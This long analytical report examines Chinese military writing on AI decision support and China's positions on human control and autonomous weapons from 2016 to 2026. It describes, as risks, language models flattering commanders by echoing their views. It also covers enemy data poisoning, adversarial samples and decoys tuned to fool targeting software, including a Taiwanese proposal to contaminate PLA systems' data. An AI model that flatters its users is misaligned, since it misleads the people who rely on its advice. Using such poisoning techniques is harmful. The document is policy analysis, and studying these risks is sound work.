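Lim offers two readings of the silence. The weaker is that nobody can write in the commission's own newspaper that its chairman's purges encourage officers to lie and so spoil the data, though PLA professionals may understand the problem well. The stronger is that PLA professionals have not seen the problem. Lim holds that open sources cannot settle which reading is right and does not rely on the stronger one.

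The weaker one seems much more likely. The commission has itself condemned fabricated training results, and an engineer who trains a model on exercise data needs only one further step to make the connection. A keyword search would also miss a hint, and Metcalf found that PLA researchers often raise awkward subjects by summarising foreign scholars. Foreigners have come close to making the connection themselves. In a 2025 analysis of China's dependence on AI, FPRI wrote that subordinates in the country's system filter intelligence to suit the leadership.

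Lim argues that even a problem the army's press cannot print is serious, because the army cannot use the press to debate it, circulate a correction or train against it. Lim is right about the press but goes too far in concluding that the army cannot address the problem at all. The PLA does much of its work in classified channels, and inspectors can punish false reports without mentioning AI. It is unclear whether they can make it safe for officers to report honestly. A commander who gets the same encouraging answer from a nervous staff and a flattering model may also mistake it for two independent opinions, when both reflect his own view.

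### Deception by an enemy

An enemy can poison an AI system's training data so that it learns something false, or slightly alter an input (creating an "adversarial sample") so that a trained model misclassifies it. An enemy can also put out decoys without tampering with the computers. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, writing in PLA Daily (2020), treat such attacks as normal because war is a contest and breaking into an opponent's systems is part of it. They add that when several sides operate systems on one battlefield, the battlefield becomes more complicated and all the systems become more fragile.

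Decoys do the most damage when the enemy knows what the software looks for. Imagine 20 real missile launchers among 80 decoys. A program that recognises 18 of the launchers and mistakes 8 decoys for real ones gives the commander a list of 26 targets, more than two thirds of them real. If the enemy redesigns the decoys so that the program mistakes half of them for launchers, the list grows to 58 targets, of which 18 are still real. A battery with 26 missiles, firing one at each of 26 targets picked at random from the longer list, would hit about eight launchers instead of 18. The program would still recognise 90 per cent of real launchers, so a commander who checked only that figure would not notice the problem.

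Taiwanese writers are already recommending such measures. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang Chih-wei fears that the PLA's decision systems can fill gaps in their picture of the battlefield and so defeat Taiwan's efforts to hide its forces. Chang therefore recommends contaminating the systems' data and using tactical deception against them.

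The remedies in Bresnick's articles are mostly technical: networks that keep working after damage, "zero-trust" security that checks every user and device even inside the network, and blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. Blockchain can show whether someone changed a report after it was filed, but it doesn't protect against reports that were false from the start because of a decoy or a lying battalion commander. Some authors would deploy very large numbers of sensors to make up for their poor quality. That works if the sensors are of different types, because a painted plywood launcher that fools one camera will fool a thousand, but may not fool a heat sensor.

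### Less time to supervise

Xu and Yang's most serious warning is about speed. As AI spreads from tactical to strategic decisions, they think human supervision may weaken greatly or disappear. They picture a fully automated battlefield where AI locks on to targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, as soon as fighting starts and plans rapid, precise strikes. The opponent then has less time to respond and more reason to strike first. This could push two governments into a war even if the software worked exactly as intended.

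They also say that no great power slows down because none dares to fall behind, so each takes risks that all would rather avoid. They call this a prisoner's dilemma. Their column is titled 管控好智能化风险 ("Keep the Risks of Intelligentization Under Control"), but it doesn't propose a way to do so. Some of the articles Takagi read warn of the same danger, that operations could move too fast for political leaders to control and a crisis could escalate by accident. One remedy in these articles is to regulate AI by keeping a human in the loop. That alone doesn't solve the problem, because a person who must give approval within seconds has only nominal control.

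More practically, Zhu and Cai argue in their column that commanders should control key actions themselves and use them to set the tempo, because planning to the second is useful only if it suits the whole operation. For the brigade at the river, software might run the convoy at full speed while a person decides when to order the crossing, regardless of the timetable. This works if the brigade has the initiative, but not if it is under missile attack, because the enemy then sets the tempo.

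Other writers in PLA Daily answer the objections with an analogy, which Takagi also reports. In the early twentieth century, London's 300,000 horses left dung in every street, and the problem seemed insoluble until cars made it irrelevant. The writers suggest that new forms of war may do the same to today's problems with AI. But cars brought problems of their own, and deception and fear of a first strike existed long before computers, so new technology may not remove them.

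### What has changed since 2022

Bresnick's study is now a record of an earlier stage. Its authors' worries have aged at very different rates.

| Worry in the articles of 2020–2022 | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI suits only narrow tasks and reasons poorly | Out of date for the leading models |
| The PLA lacks good military data | Still prominent: PLA Daily covers it far more often |
| Nobody can explain a model's answer | Largely unsolved; fluent language models can make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check |
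| Users may trust the machine too much | More serious, since a model may now also flatter them |
| AI may speed up escalation | Unresolved, while pressure to adopt AI has grown |

The last row reflects a change in attitude as much as in technology. Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* (2026) reports a PLA Daily commentary urging the army to integrate AI faster after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The commentary called the campaign a turning point and said adoption was inevitable. Two months later the newspaper published the warning about flattery. These positions are consistent, because an army that plans to use a tool everywhere has more reason to worry about its defects. Bresnick's emphasis has also changed. Lim notes that by March 2026 Bresnick and two co-authors were arguing that the PLA's adoption of AI had gone further than most observers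 assumed.

### Training commanders to check the machine

Most of the habits that PLA writers recommend concern how commanders think. Zhang and Meng want officers to give up their blind pursuit of certainty, and PLA Daily's article on command skill recommends strengthening human wisdom to meet the challenge of algorithms. These are aims, and an officer could agree with both without knowing what to do differently.

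Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang gave more practical advice in 2020, on the same page of PLA Daily as Xu and Yang. They wrote about computer wargames, but most of their advice applies to any program that forecasts. They argue that staff should not treat a result as a prediction, because war is so random that even the average of many runs may be far from what happens. Staff should instead use the program to explore, by varying the assumptions, finding out which ones change the outcome, and asking why. Hu and Wang want officers to practise this kind of thinking until they use a simulation as readily as a calculator or scrap paper.

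They also want more human intervention during the game, with computers calculating movement and fuel while people make the command decisions and judge the damage. They think wargames became less useful as computers took over, and that the famous successes, including the rehearsals for Pearl Harbor and Midway, came earlier. Midway is a poor example of this. In the best-known account of the Japanese rehearsal, the umpire overruled the dice, reduced the hits on Japan's carriers and later refloated one that had sunk. People can skew a game towards what a commander wants to hear, just as language models can. The virtual commander that Jia and colleagues built has since moved in the opposite direction, towards games with no human in the loop.

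Published accounts of training describe AI in use but do not describe officers checking it. A PLA Daily report of 17 September 2026 describes an air force simulator that displays flight curves and a tactical assessment as soon as a fighter pilot finishes a difficult manoeuvre. An intelligent system also took part in an army force-on-force exercise. Both in the simulator and at the Rocket Force brigade that the newspaper visited in October, the machine assesses people, which may teach them to accept its assessments.

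Instructors could easily test whether commanders challenge planning software by planting a false report or a bad recommendation in it. They could then record how many commanders noticed, how many objected, and how the PLA treated those whose objections turned out to be wrong. None of these writers proposes such a test, and no published account shows the PLA running one.

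## What China's 2021 position paper says about human control

On 13 December 2021, Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. Li called it China's first proposal to regulate military AI (Xinhua, 2021). The Foreign Ministry's English text, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), has fewer than 1,000 words, and only a handful of sentences concern what people must do. Chinese officials have since repeated several of those sentences.

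The paper covers eight areas. On strategic security and military policy, China asks states to develop military AI prudently, not to seek "absolute military advantage" and never to use AI to start a war. On law and ethics, it says new weapons should comply with humanitarian law. The paper discusses reliable systems and human control under technological security, and self-restraint and responsibility under research and development. The last three areas are risk management, rule-making through a universal international regime, and cooperation, which includes help for developing countries and fewer barriers to trade in technology.

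The position paper introduces its clauses with the words "China calls for the following". They are appeals to every state, and none describes what the PLA does. Most say that countries "need to" do something. "Must" appears three times, all under technological security, in the requirements for human control of weapons, efforts to make suspension possible, and the safety of data. The paper says that military AI "shall" never be a tool for starting a war, but only as something countries "need to bear in mind".

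Seven clauses concern people:

| Clause | What it would require | Does it reach a commander using planning software? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons "under human control" | People direct the weapon | Only if the software is part of a weapon system |
| "Human suspension at any time" | A way to halt the weapon after activation | Only if the software is part of a weapon system |
| "Necessary human-machine interaction" | People take part from design to use | No, since it concerns the life cycle of weapons |
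| The human as "final subject of responsibility" | States blame people, never machines | Yes |
| An "accountability mechanism for AI" | A procedure for finding out who was at fault | Yes |
| "Necessary training for operators" | Instruction for those who run the system | Yes for the officer at the keyboard, less clearly for the commander |
| "Tiered and categorized regulation" | Stricter rules for some uses than for others | Yes, since it covers all military AI |

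The clauses on control thus stop at the weapon, and those that reach a commander deal with blame, training and administration.

### Where a weapon ends

The scope of the first two clauses depends on what counts as a weapon system, a term China did not define in the paper. A working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) compiled a glossary, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), which defines a weapon as a device for directly killing an enemy, destroying facilities or defending against attack. The wider term "weapons and equipment" (武器装备) also includes other technical equipment that supports combat. The Chinese edition of the glossary cites the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms for this wider term.

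A program that compares river crossings could be equipment in this sense, but it is hardly a weapon, so the position paper's phrase "relevant weapon systems" probably doesn't cover it. Norinco's strike system is harder to classify because it tracks targets, plans strikes and distributes firing data. A government could call it a weapon system or a command tool, and a person would have to be able to stop it only if it were called a weapon system.

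### Control and suspension

"Under human control" can mean very different things. On the loosest reading, an officer controls an anti-radar drone by launching it and choosing the area it will search. On the strictest, someone must approve each shot. The suspension clause rules out some of the looser readings, since nobody can call the drone off once it has dived. Together, the two clauses describe a human on the loop.

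The English text of the position paper requires only that "efforts must be made" to ensure suspension "at any time", so a state that tried and failed would have complied. Perhaps China wanted some leeway, since a strict requirement would forbid an ordinary artillery shell, which cannot be stopped once fired. But the position paper does not distinguish between a shell and a drone that hunts for hours. It also does not address jamming, which makes the question urgent. A weapon that loses its radio link can stop by itself or continue with its last orders, and the paper does not specify which it should do.

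An officer may also use a working stop button too late. Suppose a ship's gun on automatic fires four seconds after detecting an object, and the officer at the console needs seven seconds to recognise the object as a friendly helicopter. The officer could have stopped the gun at any moment before it fired, but had no known reason to until three seconds afterwards.

Officials have used stronger wording for this clause in Chinese than appears in the English text of 2021. At a press conference on 30 November 2023, the Defence Ministry's spokesperson Wu Qian spoke of keeping weapon systems 永远处于人类控制之下, literally "forever under human control". The ministry translated this as "absolute human control", which changes the meaning, because "forever" describes how long control lasts and "absolute" describes how close it is. A captain who lets the autopilot steer, for example, is in charge for the whole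 voyage without controlling the ship absolutely. A foreign reader who relied on the translation might therefore expect a person to decide on every shot. The English text of 2021 applies neither "forever" nor "absolute" to human control.

In 2025 China sent the UN a document titled *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* ("Document Submitted by China under General Assembly Resolution 79/239 on the Opportunities and Challenges of Military Applications of AI"). It uses the phrase 确保由人控制相关武器系统, "ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems". The verb 确保 ("ensure"), which Wu had also used, asks states to bring about human control. The 2021 English wording says that weapons must be under human control, but not who must ensure it. But the 2025 sentence omits suspension at any time, the most concrete thing China had asked for.

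### Interaction across a weapon's life

China's position paper says states should implement "necessary" human-machine interaction over a weapon's entire life cycle, after considering the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. In *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治* ("The Coalition Politics of 'Human Control' in the Global Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons"), Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) trace this idea to guiding principles that the CCW's expert group agreed on in 2019. Those principles raised the possibility of building human control into different stages of a weapon's life.

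The clause sensibly covers more than the moment of firing. The engineers who choose what a missile's seeker will recognise, and the testers who find out what it mistakes for a target, may influence an attack more than the officer who launches the missile. If "entire" is taken literally, careful design cannot make up for having nobody involved during use.

The word "necessary" weakens this clause considerably, because the combat environment can be a reason for more interaction or for less. Civilians in a town are a reason to keep a person involved. Heavy jamming is a reason to build a weapon that can operate without one, and a state could argue in good faith that little interaction is necessary under jamming. The clause provides no way to decide between the two when a town full of civilians is also being jammed. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese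 Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of such interaction, and this clause is vague enough to fit most of them.

Interaction is also a weaker notion than control. An operator who clicks "confirm" forty times an hour interacts with the machine constantly.

### Responsibility, accountability and training

The paper's phrase "final subject of responsibility" is an awkward translation of 最终责任主体, the party that ultimately bears responsibility. In the Chinese text of the 2025 submission, that party is 人类, which means humans in general. The principle therefore rules out blaming the machine but does not specify which person is responsible. If the brigade's attack over the bridge fails, a state could respect the principle by blaming, for example, the commander, the staff officer who entered an old photograph, the engineers who built the program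 or the general who approved it for use.

To resolve this, an accountability mechanism would need at least a record of what the software displayed, who saw it and what they decided, but China asks for no records and names no body to examine them. Internal military discipline, which in the PLA means discipline by superiors and party organs, would satisfy the clause. The clause also doesn't protect an officer who overrules the software. An army could punish failure twice as heavily after such a decision, as in the river example, and still comply.

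Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su give the Chinese wording of the training clause as 对操作人员进行必要的培训, which matches the English, including "necessary". 操作人员 means people who operate equipment, whereas the usual word for a commander is 指挥员. A staff officer who runs the planning program is plainly an operator, but a general who reads its output on someone else's screen may not be. In 2025 China used a broader term, 人员培训 (training of personnel), which could include the general.

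The purpose of the training matters as much as who receives it. In the week China submitted the position paper, *The China AI and Autonomy Report* summarised a PLA Daily article on training officers to use AI command systems. The article's author expected the cycle of observing and deciding to shrink to seconds, and wanted officers to use the technology "correctly and skillfully" to seize the initiative. Both this training and a course in catching the software's mistakes would count as necessary training under the position paper, though they would prepare officers quite differently.

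In English, all these clauses come under the heading "research and development", so a reader might take them for duties of laboratories and manufacturers. But when China listed the eight areas in its 2025 submission, it named the fifth in Chinese as 研发操作, "research, development and operation", which also brings in the units that use the systems.

### Tiers without contents

Of the paper's proposals, tiered regulation could have applied most directly to decision-support software. A government might allow a program to schedule fuel trucks after a simple test, require much more of one that ranks targets, and ban some uses. China's call for tiers covers every military application of AI, but the paper doesn't specify the tiers, give a criterion for sorting systems into them, or identify any use that belongs in the top tier.

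The position paper doesn't mention nuclear weapons or sort autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, a distinction that China introduced in 2022. Chinese researchers were already discussing both subjects. The day after Li submitted the paper, Zhu Rongsheng, then at CISS, published *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021) ("The Challenges of Militarizing AI and Possible Chinese-American Responses"). Zhu writes that scholars had proposed various schemes for sorting AI weapons by type and level, and that most of these would ban machines that evolve by themselves and attack people autonomously, as well as the use of AI in nuclear weapons.

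The same area also calls for avoiding "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. Applied to command, this could keep a sycophantic language model out of a headquarters until someone had shown that commanders could rely on it. But China sets no test for when a technology is ready, and an army in a hurry will usually decide that its software is.

### What the commander is not asked to do

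Suppose the brigade commander glances at the screen, sees 58 per cent for the bridge and 55 for the ford, and orders the attack over the bridge within ten seconds. The commander does not know that the bridge figure depends on aerial photographs that might have missed hidden charges. The guns fire only on human orders, a trained operator ran the program, and the commander will answer for the result, so nothing here breaches any of the seven clauses.

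The paper doesn't require states to give a commander a minimum time to consider a recommendation, or to slow an operation when people can't keep up. China comes closest to requiring that users understand the software when it calls for reliable and manageable technology, but those are properties of the machine. A reliable program can still mislead a user who doesn't know the conditions in which it fails. The paper also has no provision on good judgment, such as a duty to compare the software's answer with a scout's report or a guarantee that the commander may reject that answer.

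Chinese experts were aware of these problems. In the paper of 14 December 2021, Zhu Rongsheng warned that AI could leave almost no time for decisions in a crisis, and that skewed training data could lead it to give decision-makers wrong military advice. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su later described people coming to depend on a machine's recommendations and making bad decisions because of them.

The choice of forum explains part of the gap. The CCW restricts weapons, so other delegations might have objected that staff software was outside its scope. That can't be the whole explanation, because China gave its paper a much wider title, covering military applications of AI, and used the occasion to discuss export barriers. The 2021 paper doesn't include even a vague objection like the one Jiang Bin raised in March 2026, to AI that excessively affects decisions about war.

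### A responsible first proposal, or "gibberish"

Chinese officials presented the paper as an act of leadership. Li said it "proposes solutions" and was the first document of its kind under the CCW. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin said it would promote "smart for good", according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). China Daily's editorial *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) counted it among China's efforts to lead international security governance. In a 2022 working paper, China welcomed "positive feedback" on its proposals.

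"First" is fair if it means the first general paper on military AI in that forum. China had already submitted a paper on autonomous weapons there in 2018, and Zhu Rongsheng points out that NATO and a Pentagon unit had both published principles for military AI in the two months before the 2021 paper. "Solutions" is harder to defend because, apart from the suspension clause, the paper sets out reasonable aims. That clause comes closest to a solution because an engineer could build something to satisfy it and an inspector could test it.

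The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the position paper "gibberish" and said it did not restrict machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The article is right that the paper proposes no ban, but it quotes only the passage on law and ethics, which is among the vaguest, and overlooks the demand that people control weapons and be able to suspend them. A weapon that nobody could stop would be hard to reconcile with that demand. The article's evidence on Chinese military thinking is also poor, since the colonel it quotes taught at a military institute in Taiwan.

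Megha Pardhi, an Indian specialist on the PLA, made a more careful case in Asia Times. Pardhi read the paper's language about ethics and openness as an attempt to make China look responsible, and suggested several possible motives. For example, China might expect to be well advanced by the time states agreed on rules, or it might fear that it could not catch up. The text would suit a country in either position, so it is not evidence that China is ahead or behind.

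Pardhi's objections to the substance are stronger. The paper asks states to restrict the military use of AI data, but civilian data can train a model that an army then uses. If followed, the clause would also hamper the PLA, which has asked companies for software that forecasts unrest from social-media and business data. Pardhi also argued that no blanket rule could cover technologies as different as a chatbot and a targeting program, so the paper's caveats might make it meaningless. China did propose tiered regulation, which is the obvious answer to that objection, but the proposal is incomplete because it doesn't specify any tiers.

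Pardhi also makes two comparisons with nuclear weapons, which are less convincing. Pardhi took the word "proliferation" as a sign that China regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction, but people also use the word when discussing drones. Pardhi also saw a resemblance between the clause against starting wars and a "no first use" pledge. Such a pledge rules out using a weapon first, but a state that believed itself under attack could be the first to use AI and still claim to have respected China's clause.

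Only some passages of the paper are self-serving. Asking states not to seek absolute military advantage restricts the leading power most, which in 2021 was the United States. China opposes using AI to undermine other countries' territorial security, but because it regards Taiwan as its own territory, it need not see the clause as a limit on a war there. The complaint in the final area about "overstretching the notion of national security" is aimed at restrictions on technology exports and has nothing to do with human control. The clauses on human control favour no country and, read strictly, would restrain the PLA as much as any other army.

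The more serious criticism is that the paper is vague. That is forgivable in an opening proposal to a body that works by consensus, and other governments could have asked China to fill in the details. But it counts against China that its UN submission four years later still called for people to control weapons and bear final responsibility without specifying how closely or which people. Zhu Rongsheng had suggested a modest first step, in which Chinese and American officials would discuss their governing documents, including this paper, while researchers exchanged translations and explained how they understood the words, and "control" would have been a useful word to start with.

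## China's position on autonomous weapons from 2016 to 2026

China has told the UN since 2016 that it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which Russia opposes and the United States has been reluctant to accept. But the treaty China supports would ban very little. Under the definition it gave in 2022, a weapon would be unacceptable only if it killed indiscriminately, learned things nobody expected it to and could not be stopped. A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself would remain lawful if someone could call it back, and perhaps even if nobody could.

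### The 2016 paper

China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) treats a definition of autonomous weapons as the precondition for discussing anything else. China wanted states to settle how to measure autonomy, how autonomous weapons differ from automatic and remote-controlled ones, and what part people must play. It asked for a strict definition of the human role and dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague. The complaint was reasonable, since two governments could sign a treaty containing either phrase and expect quite different things of an operator. But the same complaint applies to "under human control", which China used in its 2021 paper without defining it.

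China also argued more strongly against autonomous weapons in 2016 than in 2022. It doubted that they could tell soldiers from civilians, and denied that they could judge proportionality, the weighing of expected harm to civilians against military gain. It expected that accountability would be hard to assign, and that the weapons would make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. China thought the reviews governments normally conduct to check that their new weapons are lawful could not settle these concerns, because the reviews differ from state to state and are not binding. It therefore supported a binding protocol like the CCW's existing one on blinding lasers.

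The protocol was to cover the use of autonomous weapons, and China didn't ask anyone to stop developing them. It noted that they suit missions where nuclear, biological or chemical weapons endanger people. It asked states only to be cautious, especially around civilians, until they found a solution.

### The five traits of an unacceptable weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the CCW's expert group, proposed sorting autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. It listed five basic traits of unacceptable weapons, each of which leaves some room for argument.

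| Trait | What China means by it | What remains arguable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Whether a weapon meant only to disable could count |
| Full autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task | Whether a single radio command in mid-flight counts as intervention |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can end the operation once it has started | Whether a timer or an empty fuel tank counts as a way to end it |
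| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Whether a weapon that often makes mistakes qualifies |
| Evolution | The weapon learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Whose expectations matter, the engineer's or the commander's |

China acknowledged part of the problem and encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

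Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, argues that China would prohibit a weapon only if it had all five traits. The text supports this reading, since China suggests a legal instrument to prohibit systems "with all of the five characteristics" and does not propose a ban on any others. However, the text also says that the traits of an unacceptable weapon "include but [are] not limited to" these five. This allows for a sixth trait, but it is unclear whether that trait would be a separate reason for a ban or one more condition for the proposed ban.

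Mako also concludes that a weapon without all five traits is allowed to be autonomous, provided that people have some appropriate involvement. This goes further than the 2022 paper, in which China sets conditions for acceptable weapons too. These may have a high degree of autonomy but are "always under human control". China had not explained this phrase in 2021, but now defines it to mean that people can use the weapon in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that the weapon complies with the basic principles of humanitarian law. Nobody has to approve an attack, so an operator who can halt the weapon has control of it in this sense even if it picks every target.

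Many weapons fit neither of China's two categories. Among lethal weapons, each of the other four traits can be present or absent, which makes 16 kinds of weapon. China's ban covers one of them. An acceptable weapon must at least lack full autonomy, allow termination and not kill indiscriminately, so at most two kinds qualify, one that evolves and one that does not. That leaves at least 13 kinds that China would neither prohibit nor call acceptable. In practice Mako's reading would probably prevail, because a government that wanted to keep such a weapon could point out that no treaty prohibited it.

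### Two drones put to the test

A hypothetical army has two versions of a drone that hunts armoured vehicles. An operator launches either version towards a strip of coast, where it circles for up to three hours, identifies a vehicle with image-recognition software and dives at it without human approval. The operator can recall one version by radio, but the other has no receiver, so that an enemy cannot interfere with its commands.

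| Trait | Drone that the operator can recall | Drone that nobody can recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Full autonomy | Arguable, since the operator can intervene but approves nothing | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it looks only for armoured vehicles | No, for the same reason |
| Evolution | No, the software does not change in flight | No |
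| Result | Not banned, and acceptable if it is reliable and complies with humanitarian law | Not banned, but not acceptable either |

The recallable drone can pass under China's scheme even if no person approves any of its attacks. This arrangement is called a human on the loop, and Mako thinks the scheme fits it better than it fits a requirement to approve each strike. The result depends on the radio link. If the enemy jams the link for 40 minutes of a three-hour flight, nobody can suspend the drone during that time, and it is no different from the drone that cannot be recalled. As in 2021, China did not specify what a weapon should do when it loses its link.

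The drone without a receiver has three of the five traits. If its engineers also let it retrain itself in flight, and it started attacking fuel trucks, which nobody foresaw, it would have four. China's ban still wouldn't cover it, because it would still choose among targets. To be banned, it would have to attack regardless of what it found, and humanitarian law already forbids such attacks. The trait of indiscriminate killing therefore makes the ban nearly redundant. A protocol might still prohibit building or owning such a machine, but it would rule out hardly any use that existing law permits.

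Autonomous weapons are more likely to endanger people by misidentifying targets than by killing regardless of target. If the software mistakes one bus in twenty for a troop carrier, a fleet of these drones will target about three of the sixty buses on the coast road. The drones lack the trait because they don't kill regardless of target, but they still endanger the passengers. Mako argues more generally that weapons outside the ban could still fail to distinguish civilians reliably or to judge proportionality, especially in cluttered surroundings.

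### Why China wants a narrow definition

China openly defends its narrow approach. It argues that because civilian industry uses much of the same technology, broader talks would cause more disagreement among governments and be less likely to produce any result. It also argues that autonomy in some functions does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and even restrict peaceful uses of the technology. China also sees military benefits in autonomous weapons, which it says depend less on people and outside support and survive better in a changing battle.

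The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a good argument for a narrow ban. It forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, while leaving armies their rangefinders and target markers. A ban on all military lasers would have failed. But armies could build blinding lasers and might have wanted them. It is hard to think of an army that would want a machine with all five of the traits in China's definition, since it might attack its owner's troops and nobody could stop it.

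The CCW's ban on blinding lasers also weakens China's argument that discussing anything other than lethal weapons would be contrary to the convention's goal, because those lasers aren't designed to kill.

China's reasoning about the kill chain is also inconsistent. It argues that a reconnaissance drone, however autonomous, raises no humanitarian concern because its autonomy plays no part in the kill chain, but two paragraphs later it lists observation as a link in that chain. A drone that sends a launcher's position to a missile battery contributes to the strike, and if it mistook a civilian lorry for a launcher, the missile will hit the lorry. The planning software that PLA authors write about also contributes to a strike and can also misdirect it, but China's definition excludes this software because it carries no lethal payload.

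China also asks the expert group to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. These distinctions are useful for classifying a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water, but less useful for the hypothetical drones, which could repel a landing or support one, and which would kill the crew as well as destroy the vehicle.

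China nearly reversed its position on supervision. In 2016 it had found national weapons reviews inadequate because they vary and are not binding. In 2022 it wanted each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons according to its "national situation", and states to exchange case studies and hold workshops. These national measures would apply to all the weapons that armies want, since those would all fall into the acceptable category. However, China's training requirement became firmer. In 2021 it had asked for "necessary" training of operators, whereas in 2022 it said that those who develop and use the weapons must have "comprehensive and systematic" training.

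Mako points out that China is legally required to review new weapons as a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, but discloses very little about how it does so. Other major powers are similarly secretive. If each government defines control for itself and reviews its own weapons in private, other states have no good way to tell whether an "acceptable" weapon meets even China's conditions.

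### Calculation or competing interests

Mako regards the position as comfortable and low-risk for Beijing. China can advocate humanitarian principles while still allowing for supervised autonomy and the PLA's plans. The five traits fit this view, since they would require the PLA to give up almost nothing.

Parts of Mako's case are imprecise. Mako says China insists on "Meaningful Human Control", a term China had rejected by name in 2016, but the Chinese phrase Mako quotes is "always under human control". Mako also puts "appropriate" in quotation marks when describing the human involvement China would require. That word may come from a statement in the expert group, but China's 2022 paper asks for "necessary" human-machine interaction. These differences matter because the talks consist largely of arguments about adjectives, but they don't affect the main criticism.

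China repeatedly supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what it would cover. Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute this contradiction to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. People in each area develop their own idea of what human control and machine autonomy should be, and these ideas pull China's position in different directions. On this account, the ambivalence need not be deliberate deception.

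The 2022 paper may combine the demands of several groups. Officials who promote the AI industry would want the sentence that protects peaceful uses, the PLA would want the one about survival on the battlefield, and diplomats seeking support from governments that favour a treaty would want some kind of ban. These attributions are guesses, but combining such demands could easily produce categories with a gap between them and a kill chain with more steps in one paragraph than in another.

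The two explanations are compatible, because a government can exploit an ambiguity it didn't design, but they lead to different expectations. If the narrow definition is a settled strategy, other states can expect China to defend it as long as the PLA wants autonomous weapons. If it reflects a balance among institutions, it could change when one of them gains influence, so foreign governments would benefit from finding out which Chinese officials want stricter rules.

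### The 2025 statements and the abstention

China made three relevant statements in 2025, none more specific than the 2022 paper. In April, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) proposed testing military AI according to its level of risk, and again left each country to develop its own rules "based on their national conditions".

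In October, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that China supported negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". China also asked states to show restraint in developing AI weapons, going further than in 2016, when it urged caution about their use. Mako quotes a 2024 statement that uses the phrase "when conditions are ripe", probably another translation of the same Chinese phrase. In both years China wanted states to agree first on what the weapons are and what the rules would cover.

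Negotiators would argue most about the definition, because it decides which weapons a treaty affects. If they must agree on it before negotiations begin, any state that dislikes the treaty can prevent negotiations from starting by disputing the definition. China had also made its support depend on the definition in 2016, but it had not yet put off negotiations until an unspecified time.

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee adopted draft resolution L.41, which called for completing the elements of an instrument before the CCW's review conference a year later. According to Mako, 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Such resolutions are not binding, so China could have voted in favour without accepting any restriction on the PLA. The abstention is therefore better evidence of China's enthusiasm for a treaty than its support for one at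 some later date. Abstaining still distanced China from the United States and Russia.

China's preference for the CCW only partly explains the abstention, because the resolution built on the work of the CCW's own expert group. Later that month, China asked for "substantive progress as soon as possible" in that group in its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's annual meeting. The abstention and this request are consistent if China's objection is to pressure from a majority. The paper deals mainly with the CCW as a whole, including landmines and aid, and has little more than a paragraph on military AI. It doesn't mention the five traits or human control of weapons, and it doesn't repeat China's October support for a binding instrument. Mako finds the five-trait threshold unchanged in China's contributions to the 2025 expert sessions, so its omission from the paper is probably not a retreat.

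Chinese officials continued to call for human control in 2026, including Defence Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin in March. In June, disarmament ambassador Shen Jian described military AI as an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). A government that holds this view will want to regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them.

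### What China accepted in September 2026

The expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran into the next morning, by adopting a report that all its members could accept. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a few days later at a meeting to prepare the review conference, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). By his account, the report characterises lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. It requires human control and judgment so that their use complies with the law, and specifies how people exercise that control and judgment. It also covers measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, understanding the weapon's likely effects, and accountability.

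China joined a consensus on "human judgment", one of the two phrases it had called vague ten years earlier. It may have been satisfied because the report specifies how people exercise that judgment, which is what it had asked for in 2016. Or it may have gone along with the other states. Accepting the elements committed China to little, because states adopted them without deciding whether to make them law.

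Other governments had weakened the text first. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed a *Washington Post* report that American and Russian diplomats had pushed to delete several provisions for the safe use of AI weapons. Xinhua has a strong interest in publicising obstruction by other countries, but the original reporting came from an American newspaper.

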